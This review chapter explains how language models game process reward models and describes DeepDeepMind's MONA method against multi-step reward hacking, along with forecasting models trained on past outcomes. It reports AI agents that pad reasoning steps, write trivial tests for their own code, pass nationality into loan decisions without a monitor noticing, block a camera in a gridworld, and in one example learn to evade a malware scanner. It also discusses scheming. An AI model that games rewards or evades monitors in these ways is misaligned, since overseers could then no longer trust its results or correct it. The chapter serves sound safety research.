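Language models solve mathematics problems by writing out a chain of steps, and a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. Some PRMs estimate whether a step is correct, while others are value functions, which estimate the chance that the solution will be correct given the steps so far. Zhang counts both kinds as proxies unless someone calibrates them, for example by having the language model continue from a step many times and recording how often it succeeds.

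A PRM's score serves as a prediction when it is used to choose among finished answers. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (*Stop Summation*, 2025) used one to pick the best of 1,024 answers to each problem in the MATH benchmark. Accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 42.4% for a single answer and 57.4% for a majority vote. The model that wrote the answers had not been trained on the scores, so it could not have learned their weaknesses.

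The score can also remain a prediction in training if training uses it as a potential and bases the actual reward on the checked answer. It becomes a goal when training adds up the scores or uses them as the only reward.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a model on the sum of its scores for individual reasoning steps, alongside a reward for correct answers. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored 0.98 and 0.96 without solving anything. It then wrote steps of a single word or emoji, and its total reached 146.42.

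One remedy, called Delta, uses the difference between the scores of adjacent steps, so most of the scores cancel, much as potentials do. The other, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so extra steps can't raise the total. Both made training more stable.

### How the gaming changes with the formula

Later experiments combined step scores in other ways, and each formula led to a different kind of gaming. Cheng and colleagues compared using the sum of the step scores with using only the lowest one. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues trained a small model with GRPO on two publicly available PRMs, Skywork and Qwen, with no reward for correct answers. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports on several mixtures of step scores and final verdicts.

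| Step scores used in training | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| Sum (Cheng and colleagues) | plan without solving the problem |
| Lowest score (Cheng and colleagues) | write "Thank you" or nothing at all |
| Lowest score, Qwen PRM (Tiwari and colleagues) | write one sentence promising to solve the problem |
| Final step's score, Skywork PRM (Tiwari and colleagues) | write elaborate but wrong solutions |
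| Average step score mixed with the final verdict (*ScalePRM*) | write more and more steps |
| Scores divided by the number of steps (*ScalePRM*) | write a single step |

Adding up positive step scores rewards padding. If the reward is instead the lowest step score, an extra step can never raise it, so the safest answer stops before making any claim that could be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another option, in which each step earns the logarithm of its estimated probability of being correct. These logarithms are never positive, so ten steps at 90% score −1.05 in total, while an empty answer scores 0. A reward for the correct final answer can outweigh this incentive to say little.

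The model began gaming the step scores much sooner when it was rewarded for their sum than when it was rewarded for the lowest one. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training with the sum collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 the average score on five mathematics tests had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. With the lowest score, the average rose to 49.3% before gaming began at update 270. Training on checked answers alone reached a slightly lower 48.3%, and models trained with step scores needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems. Step rewards can therefore speed up learning considerably if the developer stops training before gaming begins.

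Tiwari and colleagues' model showed no such period of improvement. Skywork's score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. Qwen's score reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 updates, and accuracy fell to zero. To separate style from content, the researchers reworded the Skywork-trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score dropped from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model's average was 0.246, so 43% of the gain from training came from wording.

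The test conditions were unusually unfavorable to the PRMs. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters and trained on problems from AIME, a difficult competition for secondary-school students, so it had almost no chance of raising its score by solving them. Cheng and colleagues used problems that their models were capable of solving. But developers may most want step rewards for tasks where models still rarely succeed.

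Similar gaming occurs outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that was trained to critique answers and received a process reward when its critiques resembled human ones. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, abandoned process reward models early in the development of its R1 reasoning model. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company found steps hard to define and judge, and concluded that a learned step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

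### A few checked answers

Cheng and colleagues reduced the gaming by adding a reward for correct final answers on 800 of their 8,000 training problems. Training stayed stable, and the average test score rose from 49.3% to 53.3%. Nearly all of that gain came from one test of 40 questions. On the other four tests, the average rose from 45.4% to 46.0%. Two other base models gained two and three points overall, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than the four-point gain in the main result.

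The checks also had to be good. When the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores in another run, the model began to write long, repetitive answers that the automatic checker marked as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

The remedy also requires some true outcomes to arrive while training is under way.

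## Training that ignores later rewards: the MONA experiments

Checked answers reduce the gaming of step scores by tying training more closely to final results. Researchers at Google DeepMind propose the opposite for tasks where the final result may be a misleading reward. In their method, an action's reward combines its immediate result with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. What actually happens later does not affect how training updates that action.

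*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a training method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Training optimises each action only for its immediate reward, while the overseer considers later consequences when deciding whether to approve it. The method aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which several actions succeed only together. Suppose an agent can disable a sensor at step 3, which earns nothing, and then collect an undeserved reward at step 20. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes part of the credit for step 20 back to step 3. Under MONA, disabling the sensor earns only the approval it gets at the time. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the trick, as long as they judge disabling the sensor to be no better than continuing the task.

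The idea goes back to Christiano's proposal that an overseer should predict an action's long-run consequences and reward the action immediately, based on that prediction. This suits slow outcomes because training doesn't have to wait for them. It also keeps noise from later steps out of each action's update, and that noise is much of the reason training on long episodes takes so many samples.

### From one step to the whole episode

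With r₀ again as the reward for the current step and T as the last step, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action with the highest expected return,

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T].

MONA looks for the action with the highest value of

r₀ + A₀,

where A₀ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. To train a neural network this way, a developer cuts each recorded episode into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each reward and runs the usual policy-gradient update. Most training with process reward models also scores individual steps, but it then optimises the sum of the scores, so an early step can still earn credit for making later scores higher.

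Farquhar and colleagues also describe versions in between, which they call M-step myopia. These count the rewards for the current step and the next M steps, followed by the overseer's approval:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴹr_M + A_(M+1)].

Discounting reduces the weight of later rewards, but this formula gives no direct weight to rewards more than M steps ahead. Those rewards can still affect training indirectly. If M is 1, the update for step 1 counts the reward at step 2, but what the agent does at step 2 depends on training that counted the reward at step 3. Farquhar and colleagues expect these indirect effects to be milder than the effects of counting every reward, though hard to predict.

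A longer horizon usually brings a higher return, but not always. In a counterexample from the paper, an agent chooses between two paths of three steps each:

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | +1 | −10 | +100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | +10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that counts one step takes the upper path, which happens to be right. An agent that counts two steps compares −9 with +9 and takes the lower path. Only an agent that counts all three steps has a good reason to take the upper path.

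How well a one-step agent does depends on the approval it receives. If the approval equals the value function of the best possible policy, MONA finds a best policy, just as one-step choices were enough in the three-state example once its designer used the true values as a potential. If the approval comes from the value function of an imperfect expert, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Suppose an expert's usual first move leads to success 50% of the time, but the expert would succeed 70% of the time after a different first move. An agent that imitated the expert would succeed 50% of the time, while MONA would choose the better first move and succeed at least 70% of the time. Both results measure success by the reward the designer wrote, which may not be what the designer wants.

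### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues make the safety argument precise with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each quantity to the quantities it affects. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that quantity, to a reward that counts in its objective. Theorem 3.1 in *MONA* applies this test to an action aᵢ that leads to the situation sᵢ:

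- With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has an incentive to control every situation and every reward from step i to the end of the episode.
- With MONA, it has an incentive to control only sᵢ, the immediate reward and the approval.

The proof consists of following the arrows from the action aᵢ. The action affects sᵢ, which affects the next situation and, through it, every later reward. Under MONA these effects remain, but the objective for aᵢ includes no later reward, so those paths don't lead to anything the agent gains from.

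The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, because it can earn more by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. The result also requires that the approval not depend on later events. If the overseer waits five steps before giving it, the action can affect the approval through what happens in those steps, and the agent again has an incentive to control them.

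### An agent that writes its own tests

In one of the paper's three experiments, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem in plain English, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote code to pass them. This imitates a situation in which people rely on an AI system to help measure its own work. The researchers had 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation.

A fixed model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character. An agent could therefore cheat by writing correct tests that all had the same answer, such as 0, and code that always returned that answer.

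An example with invented scores shows how MONA differs from ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose the grader gives thorough tests 0.95 and trivial ones 0.90, and the agent's code passes 60% of the thorough tests but all the trivial ones. The reward for test-writing has a weight of 0.1. Before the length penalty, thorough tests give a total reward of 0.095 + 0.60 = 0.695 and trivial ones give 0.09 + 1.00 = 1.09, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests. MONA updates the test-writing step by comparing only 0.095 with 0.09, so it favours thorough tests. The length penalty strengthens the incentive to cheat, because it takes between 0.2 and 1.0 from typical answers, and very short code can pass trivial tests.

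Farquhar and colleagues trained agents with both methods, using the same rewards and ten random seeds for each. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than MONA's agents on their own tests, but lower on good tests that the agents never saw. Agents trained by either method tried trivial tests during training, so the difference wasn't simply that MONA's agents never found that strategy.

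The setup was somewhat artificial. Gemini already solved such problems well, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for improvement. They think this subtly affected what the model tried during training.

In an interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, why MONA's agents didn't write trivial tests anyway, since a grader that checked only correctness would score them just as highly. Lindner replied that the grader probably also gave higher scores to more comprehensive tests, although it wasn't instructed to. The team had not tried a grader that scored correctness alone. MONA removed the reward for making the second step easier, but it didn't supply a reward for good tests. Here that reward was probably a side effect of using a language model as the grader. If the grader had happened to give higher scores to short, simple tests, MONA's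 agents would have learned to write those instead.

### Loan decisions without nationality

Farquhar and colleagues also generated loan applications in which nationality always matched the correct decision. Cash flow, meaning whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses, matched it 70% of the time. The researchers wanted an agent that ignored nationality even though using it would earn more reward.

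The agent, again Gemini 1.5 Flash, first summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitoring model penalised any direct or indirect mention of nationality in the summary. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that relied on cash flow could be right 70% of the time and average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

Over five random seeds, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored close to perfect. The monitor gave them almost no penalties, less than 0.002 on a scale that runs to 1. To test whether nationality affected the agents' decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. Scores dropped sharply, so nationality was influencing the decisions without the monitor detecting it. MONA's agents also avoided penalties, but their scores were much lower, at about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little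 difference to those scores.

Under ordinary training, a summary that passes on nationality earns credit when the later decision proves correct. Under MONA, only the monitor scores the summary, so training doesn't reward passing on nationality. Nothing rewards a useful summary either, so Filan asked how the agent could still make good decisions. Lindner answered that the applications were short and the summaries had no length limit, so the agent could repeat everything relevant. For longer documents, he would add approval for including the relevant facts.

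Filan also pointed out that a summary might accidentally contain traces of nationality, and that MONA would reward the decision step for using them. Lindner agreed that this might happen with stronger training. The experiment therefore shows that MONA removes the reward for deliberately passing on forbidden information, but it is weaker evidence that such information can't reach the decision step.

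### Blocking the camera

Both language-model tasks have only two steps. For longer episodes, Farquhar and colleagues used a simulated four-by-four grid, based on a 2015 proposal by Stuart Armstrong. The agent can push two boxes. It earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole in the corner and loses 0.01 for each step. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, but a camera pointed at the hole ends it early when it detects a box going in.

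The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. But if the agent first pushes a box into the camera's line of sight, it can get both boxes into the hole. If the intended behaviour takes 10 steps and the two-box strategy takes 25, their rewards are about 0.9 and 1.75, respectively.

To calculate approval, the researchers first found the best policy under an ideal reward, which is positive for the first box and negative for any further ones. They then scored each action by the expected return from following this policy afterwards. Since the policy never pushes in a second box, blocking the camera doesn't increase its expected return and so receives no extra approval.

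With perfect approval, a one-step agent behaved as intended. As the horizon grew, agents began to block the camera, at first only from starting positions where doing so took fewer steps. With a long enough horizon, they always blocked it. With random errors added to the approval, agents with a short horizon failed at the task, those with an intermediate horizon did what the designers wanted, and those with a long horizon blocked the camera.

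A longer horizon compensates for poor approval because the agent can discover for itself what the overseer misjudged. But once the horizon is long enough to include both blocking the camera and the second box, the agent also discovers the trick. Errors in the approval mainly raise the minimum horizon for competence and have less effect on the horizon at which hacking begins, so the safe range shrinks mainly at its lower end. Lindner told Filan that even with noisy approval, the range was about 5 to 15 steps.

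In other runs, agents trained without approval needed a longer horizon to succeed at all, but they avoided hacking better than agents with very noisy approval. The range of safe horizons extended further when the trick required more boxes to block the camera. A real developer wouldn't know how many steps the shortest harmful trick takes and would have to guess conservatively.

The main results in this environment come from an exact calculation, but Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks in it. Ordinary training led to camera-blocking in two of three trials, while training with MONA produced the intended behaviour. In another test, they started with a network that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA made it stop. This is evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering that it can block the camera.

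Lindner was surprised that random errors in the approval mattered so little, but he regards them as a fairly harmless kind of error. An overseer who consistently liked actions that happened to set up a hack would be more dangerous. The same distinction between random and consistent errors applied to simulated outcomes.

### A learned overseer

The approval came from a well-behaved policy derived from a reward that already described the right behaviour. Real developers rarely have such a reward. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried replacing this approval with one learned from examples. One classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to an episode of intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it belonged to an episode of hacking. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

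| Training | Intended behaviour | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 11.9% | 0.0% |

The figures for ordinary training and perfect approval come from data the MONA team released, so they confirm the published analysis but are not an independent replication. Heath also repackaged the code and reproduced the exact calculation. Only the learned-approval result comes from new neural-network training.

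The 0.0% hacking rate for learned approval is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that almost never completes the task has little opportunity to hack. The best run lasted 1,536 steps, enough for about 30 full-length episodes, while the original runs lasted about a million steps. Most configurations also had only one random seed. Heath acknowledges that longer training might either make the agent competent or lead it to hack again.

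The design also gives up an advantage of MONA, which is supposed to work even when nobody can recognise the hack. Training the second classifier requires someone who can already label episodes as hacking. If nobody can, a learned overseer would have to rely on other evidence about which actions are useful.

### Costs and the choice of step

MONA can't prevent single-step reward hacking. In the programming task, an agent could write good tests and then write code that hard-coded the expected answers instead of solving the problem. This sometimes happened, and the researchers relied on the length penalty to discourage it. Lindner points out that standard training on human ratings is already close to MONA, since developers usually optimise one response at a time. GPT-4o's flattery was a problem within single responses, so switching to MONA would not have removed it.

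In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that single-step hacks are easier to deal with than multi-step ones, because a single action offers fewer ways to tamper with the evaluation, has a smaller effect on the world, and starts from a situation that people still understand. This is plausible for small steps, but a step that contains an entire program or a persuasive essay already gives the agent a good deal of room to tamper with the evaluation or affect the world.

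The method also makes agents less likely to find good strategies that no overseer would foresee. The standard example is move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a mistake and later considered it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would struggle to find such a move, because the overseer wouldn't have approved of it.

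Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks this example may be too pessimistic. Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, so a panel of strong players might have given it reasonable approval. Some of the new openings that Go programs discovered made sense to people only after about ten more moves. Filan suggested training a Go program on a good amateur's approval and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. This test would measure the loss in performance, which the three MONA experiments can't do because their rewards were deliberately faulty.

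Choosing the size of a step involves the same compromise as choosing M. Lindner would make steps as long as possible, provided the model can't cause a catastrophe, or prepare one that nobody could reverse, within a single step. For a research task, that might mean judging an hour's work at a time instead of a day's. An eight-hour task then needs eight judgements instead of one, each from someone who can tell whether the approach is sensible. Collecting them would probably cost more than the simpler training saves. But Lindner reports that in some experiments MONA learned good opening steps sooner and then explored from there.

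Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on current systems. They wrote in early 2025 that reward hacking still did limited harm, and that developers could usually detect it and change the reward. MONA would also lower the measured reward almost by definition. They make an exception for safety properties where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

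The exception matters because training against a monitor can make it less useful. Suppose an agent meant to earn money discovers that it can do so with ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If the developer penalises whatever the scanner catches and continues with ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent may learn to evade the scanner instead of giving up ransomware. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to breeding resistant bacteria with a weak antibiotic.

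### Ngo's arguments against myopic training

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had criticised this family of methods in a 2020 post, *Arguments against myopic training*. He argued, among other things, that myopic training moves the hardest work from the agent to the overseer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent discovers which plans succeed, whereas an overseer who gives approval has to work that out in advance.

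The usual reply is that judging a plan is easier than inventing one. Lindner says he often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent when he would never have thought of it himself. An overseer could also get help from other AI systems, for example by having two of them argue about whether a step is wise. But the reply applies only to plans that an overseer can evaluate before they are tried, and the bakery decision is hard for anyone to evaluate in advance.

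Ngo also argued that if people could give perfect approval, they could turn it into a perfect reward for ordinary training. One way to do this is to pay the agent

reward = approval of the chosen action − highest approval of any available action.

The most approved action then earns 0, and every other action earns less. An ordinary reinforcement learner gets the highest return by always taking the most approved action, as a myopic learner would. The conversion is practical only when there are few enough actions to compare.

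People who replied to Ngo in 2020 conceded the point about perfect feedback but thought imperfect feedback was different. An agent that earns a reward for every berry it collects has a reason to seize control of anything that would help it collect more. An overseer who mistakenly approves of collecting too many berries would still disapprove when the agent began to seize control. On this view, a small mistake in approval probably can't encourage a disaster the way a small mistake in a reward can. The argument is convincing when the overseer can see that a step is harmful, but less convincing when each harmful step looks like ordinary work.

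Another objection is that overseers can be wrong about the future they imagine. Filan recounts an example from Ngo's post in which an AI is writing a book. The overseer reads the opening paragraph and imagines the finished book, which will be persuasive propaganda for AI. If the overseer expects to like the book, or expects it to sell well, they approve the opening paragraph. The AI is then rewarded for the first step of a harmful plan, even though training optimizes only one step ahead.

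Lindner accepts that a policy which does this could be optimal under MONA, but he doubts that training would find it, because each step towards it would have to earn more approval than honest work. Filan answers that the steps could earn that approval if the overseer foresees a good result without seeing how it comes about. Suppose an AI sets up a company with instructions to make a profit. An overseer may correctly predict that the company will make one, without knowing that it will do so by cheating its customers.

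MONA fails when the overseer foresees a plan's profit but not the cheating. An overseer who can't foresee the profit gives no approval for it, and one who foresees both disapproves. Lindner thinks this failure is unlikely when the overseer is a person who thinks the plan through, but more likely with a prediction market, where traders can bet that a plan will succeed without anyone asking how.

Ngo and those who replied to him agreed that training which looks one step ahead need not produce a system that thinks only one step ahead. A language model learns by predicting one token at a time, yet it can write a coherent paragraph. In *Open Problems in Myopia*, Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger call an agent "time-limited myopic" if the agent itself gives the future no weight. Such an agent, when imitating a person, would never imitate badly now to make its later task easier. MONA changes the training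 objective, and the resulting agent might or might not be myopic in this sense.

A more specific concern is scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals during training in order to gain power. In his report on scheming, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks it becomes more likely when models are trained to pursue long-term goals, whether the training uses long episodes or short ones meant to encourage long-term planning. MONA is training of the second kind, because the overseer's approval encourages long-term planning in short episodes. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that an agent might develop its own goals and choose a single action that commits its later selves to them. MONA doesn't reward such an action unless the overseer approves of it, but it can't guarantee that the agent won't take one.

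### Foresight or hindsight

MONA requires that approval not depend on the actual outcome. This conflicts with the shopping study, RLHS, in which ratings made before the outcome rewarded an assistant for misleading customers. MONA's rule also excludes step scores that a developer calculates by continuing from each step and recording how often the agent succeeds.

Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when a developer breaks the rule. In the loan task, they had a frozen copy of the model, which training didn't change, make a decision from each summary, and they used the result of that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent being trained still looked only one step ahead, but nationality began to affect its decisions again because training now rewarded it for writing summaries that helped the frozen copy get a good result.

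The paper sets out six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Source of the approval | What it stops rewarding | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer imagines finishing the task personally | steps that wouldn't help the overseer finish | persuasion within a step; good plans beyond the overseer's ability are lost |
| The overseer judges the step, assuming that the agent will continue | steps whose benefit the overseer can't see | persuasion within a step; good plans that the overseer doesn't understand are lost |
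| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | steps whose benefit the forecaster can't see | hacks that the forecaster expects to pay but doesn't report as hacks |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality | hacks that the overseer is very unlikely to complete | hacks that the agent can lead the overseer to complete unknowingly |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | hacks that rely on something the simulator lacks | all other hacks |
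| The agent finishes the task in reality | nothing | everything that ordinary training rewards |

The frozen copy belongs in the fourth row, taking the overseer's place. The well-behaved policy in the camera experiment effectively belongs there too, because the approval in that experiment was the return this policy would really have earned. The camera version was safe because that policy would never have completed the trick, but the frozen loan officer would use whatever the summary gave it. So when approval depends on a simulated outcome, its safety depends heavily on who or what carries out the remaining steps.

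RLHS is also closest to the fourth row, with a simulated customer finishing the task. The assistant could still lead that customer to a purchase that scored well for the wrong reason, as it did with the dishwasher.

In each study, the researchers chose a task where the signal supported by the other study fails. In the television task, the outcome was trustworthy, but the customer's forecast rested entirely on what the assistant had said. In the loan task, the designers considered the outcome a bad guide because it rewarded the use of nationality. The monitor's judgement of the summary was narrow, but it didn't reward using nationality.

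Farquhar and colleagues think misleading customers is a single-step problem. They would keep foresight feedback and improve the overseer's judgement with scalable oversight, methods that help people evaluate work they couldn't assess unaided. This would be easy in the shop, because a rater with the product list could reject a false claim without simulating a purchase. The bakery case has no equivalent list. A better-informed overseer would know more about rents and local competition, but would still have to predict whether customers would come.

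The choice between hindsight and foresight feedback therefore depends on which error is likely to be worse. Hindsight is more attractive when the outcome is a good measure of what the user wants and the agent has little power to corrupt it. If a capable agent could tamper with the measurement, or score well through conduct that nobody would approve, foresight becomes more attractive. An assistant that gives career advice over many months may present both problems, but neither study tested such a task.

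### A proposed ban on long-term planners

MONA is meant to make the training of capable agents safer. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, argue that developers shouldn't build the most capable long-term planners at all. The five authors, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, maintain that reinforcement-learning agents, and long-term planning agents more generally, have an incentive to deceive people and escape human control.

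Cohen and colleagues also expect tests to miss this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent, because it could behave well until a test ended. They therefore want to prohibit developers from building such agents and to strictly control the resources needed to build them. They would support the ban with mandatory reporting and controls on production.

The case for a ban depends on the claim that tests can't reliably distinguish dangerous planners from safe ones. Otherwise, a regulator could require a test and permit the agents that passed. The loan experiment gives this claim some small-scale support, because the monitor reported almost no violations while nationality was driving the decisions. But the researchers did detect the problem by changing the nationality and seeing the decisions change, which they could do because they knew what to look for.

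A ban would also make agents perform worse on some tasks. In the simulated produce wholesaler, optimising daily scores reduced 90-day profit, and some real tasks will similarly need an agent to consider distant consequences. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much of the planning human overseers can do.

Drafting the law would be difficult too, because "long-term planning" could refer to either the training or the behaviour. An agent trained with MONA has an optimisation horizon of one step, but with good approval it can carry out a long plan. If its approval came from real outcomes, as in the last row of the table, the horizon would still formally be one step, but the agent would have the same incentives as in ordinary reinforcement learning. A rule about the training horizon would permit both agents, while a rule about behaviour might prohibit both, even though a person had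 judged every step the first one took.

Osogami (2025), in *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences*, proposes regulating agents by how far they act on their own rather than by the computing power behind them. A regulator could observe this more easily than a training objective. But the length of an action sequence depends on what counts as one action. A working day might consist of eight tasks or several thousand clicks, so a legal limit would face the same problem as MONA's choice of step size.

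## Learning from outcomes already known: forecasting models

Christiano's proposal and MONA both need an overseer who can predict how an action will turn out. Developers can train a language model to forecast without waiting for new outcomes by asking it about past events whose outcomes are not in its training text. If that text stops in June 2024, for example, a developer in 2026 can ask about an election held in February 2025. The model gives a probability, and the developer looks up the result and computes the reward at once. A few days of training can then cover thousands of events that took weeks or months to unfold.

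### The Brier score

The reward has to make an honest probability the best answer. Most of this work uses the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = (p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, so the reward is the negative of the score. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

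If the true probability is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. The table compares the Brier score with the unsquared gap between forecast and result for an event with a true probability of 70%.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected unsquared gap |
|---|---|---|
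| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Training on the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome would teach the model to give probabilities of 0% or 100%. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if only the true probability gives the best expected result. The squared gap is strictly proper, and so is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, but the logarithm's penalty for a confident mistake has no limit.

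The remaining 0.21 comes from chance, so even an honest forecaster can't avoid it, and this noise makes learning slow. On events with a true probability of 70%, a forecast of 70% beats one of 80% by only 0.01 on average, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.09. The average lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions.

### Results so far

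In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price serves as their collective estimate of the event's probability. For each question, the researchers picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. Later runs added about 100,000 questions that a language model generated from sources such as news articles.

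On 1,265 later questions, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.215. The best trained version scored 0.190, closing about two-fifths of the gap to the market's 0.151. OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202. The comparison slightly favors the trained model because its score combines seven forecasts per question.

Several groups have since used the method on other models. *Future-as-Label* uses the logarithmic score as the reward. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained a model to forecast from research that other AI agents had gathered. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the model do its own searches and forecast each event on several dates before the event resolved.

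| Work | Model | Training questions | Test score before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 10,000 from Polymarket, about 100,000 generated | Brier 0.215 | 0.190 |
| *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 generated | Brier 0.247 | 0.179 |
| Thinking Machines | gpt-oss-120b | about 10,000 generated | Metaculus score 38.6 | 45.8 |
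| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 events, 3,965 dated forecasts | multi-option Brier 0.731 | 0.626 |

The rows use different questions and scales, so only the change within each row means much. On the scale used by Metaculus, a forecasting site, higher is better. Always answering 50% scores 0, and perfect foresight scores 100. The multi-option Brier score adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for every possible answer, and spreading the probability evenly would score 0.771.

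The Mantic result calls for some caution. Its training questions run to December 2025 and its test questions come from the second quarter of that year, so training may have taught the model something about the test period. In *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), a small trained model scored 0.254 on 265 questions and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, where lower is better. That gap is negligible, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than either model.

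Ye and colleagues also tested what their model had learnt. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. When the same model read articles found by the trained model instead of the untrained one, its score improved by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities, and a smaller part from finding better evidence.

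### How training can distort an honest score

A training method can remove a proper score's incentive for honest forecasts by altering the score, as GRPO does when it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and the model's two attempts answer 68% and 72%. If the event happens, the higher answer scores better by 0.024. If it doesn't, the lower answer scores better by 0.056. Since 0.7 × 0.024 = 0.3 × 0.056, the two differences cancel on average and the model stays near 70%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size. The higher answer still scores better 70% of the time, so the model drifts towards 100%.

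Turtel and colleagues saw this happen. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many at exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without it. Ye and colleagues prove that the division can also distort forecasts with more than two possible outcomes. In their experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats extreme forecasts as a general risk of training on outcomes and suggests stopping training early, but these comparisons suggest that the division is a major cause.

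With open-ended questions, a scoring rule can also leave a model little reason to guess when it is unsure. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to name an answer, such as the next prime minister of Ukraine, and state its confidence. Under their version of the Brier score, an answer with zero confidence scores 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right, stated with 5% confidence, scores only 0.0025 on average, and the model answered "Unknown" to about 40% of questions. Adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer raises that guess's average score to 0.0525 without changing which stated confidence scores best. With this change, "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

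### Answers that leak

The method works only if the model can't find out what happened. The announced end date of a model's training text is unreliable, so Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, recommend treating the model's release date as the safe limit. Search is a bigger risk. A forecaster needs recent news, and developers often supply it by limiting a search to pages from before a given date.

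El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked how well these date filters work on about 390 resolved questions:

| Search engine | Questions with a major leak | Questions with the answer revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 71% | 41% |
| DuckDuckGo | 81% | 55% |

One question was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter returned a 2016 article whose sidebar linked to news of a launch in December 2023. On 93 questions where Google results contained the answer, a language model's Brier score was 0.242 with pages that didn't reveal it and 0.108 with pages that did. The average effect on all questions would be smaller, because the researchers chose these 93 for their leaks.

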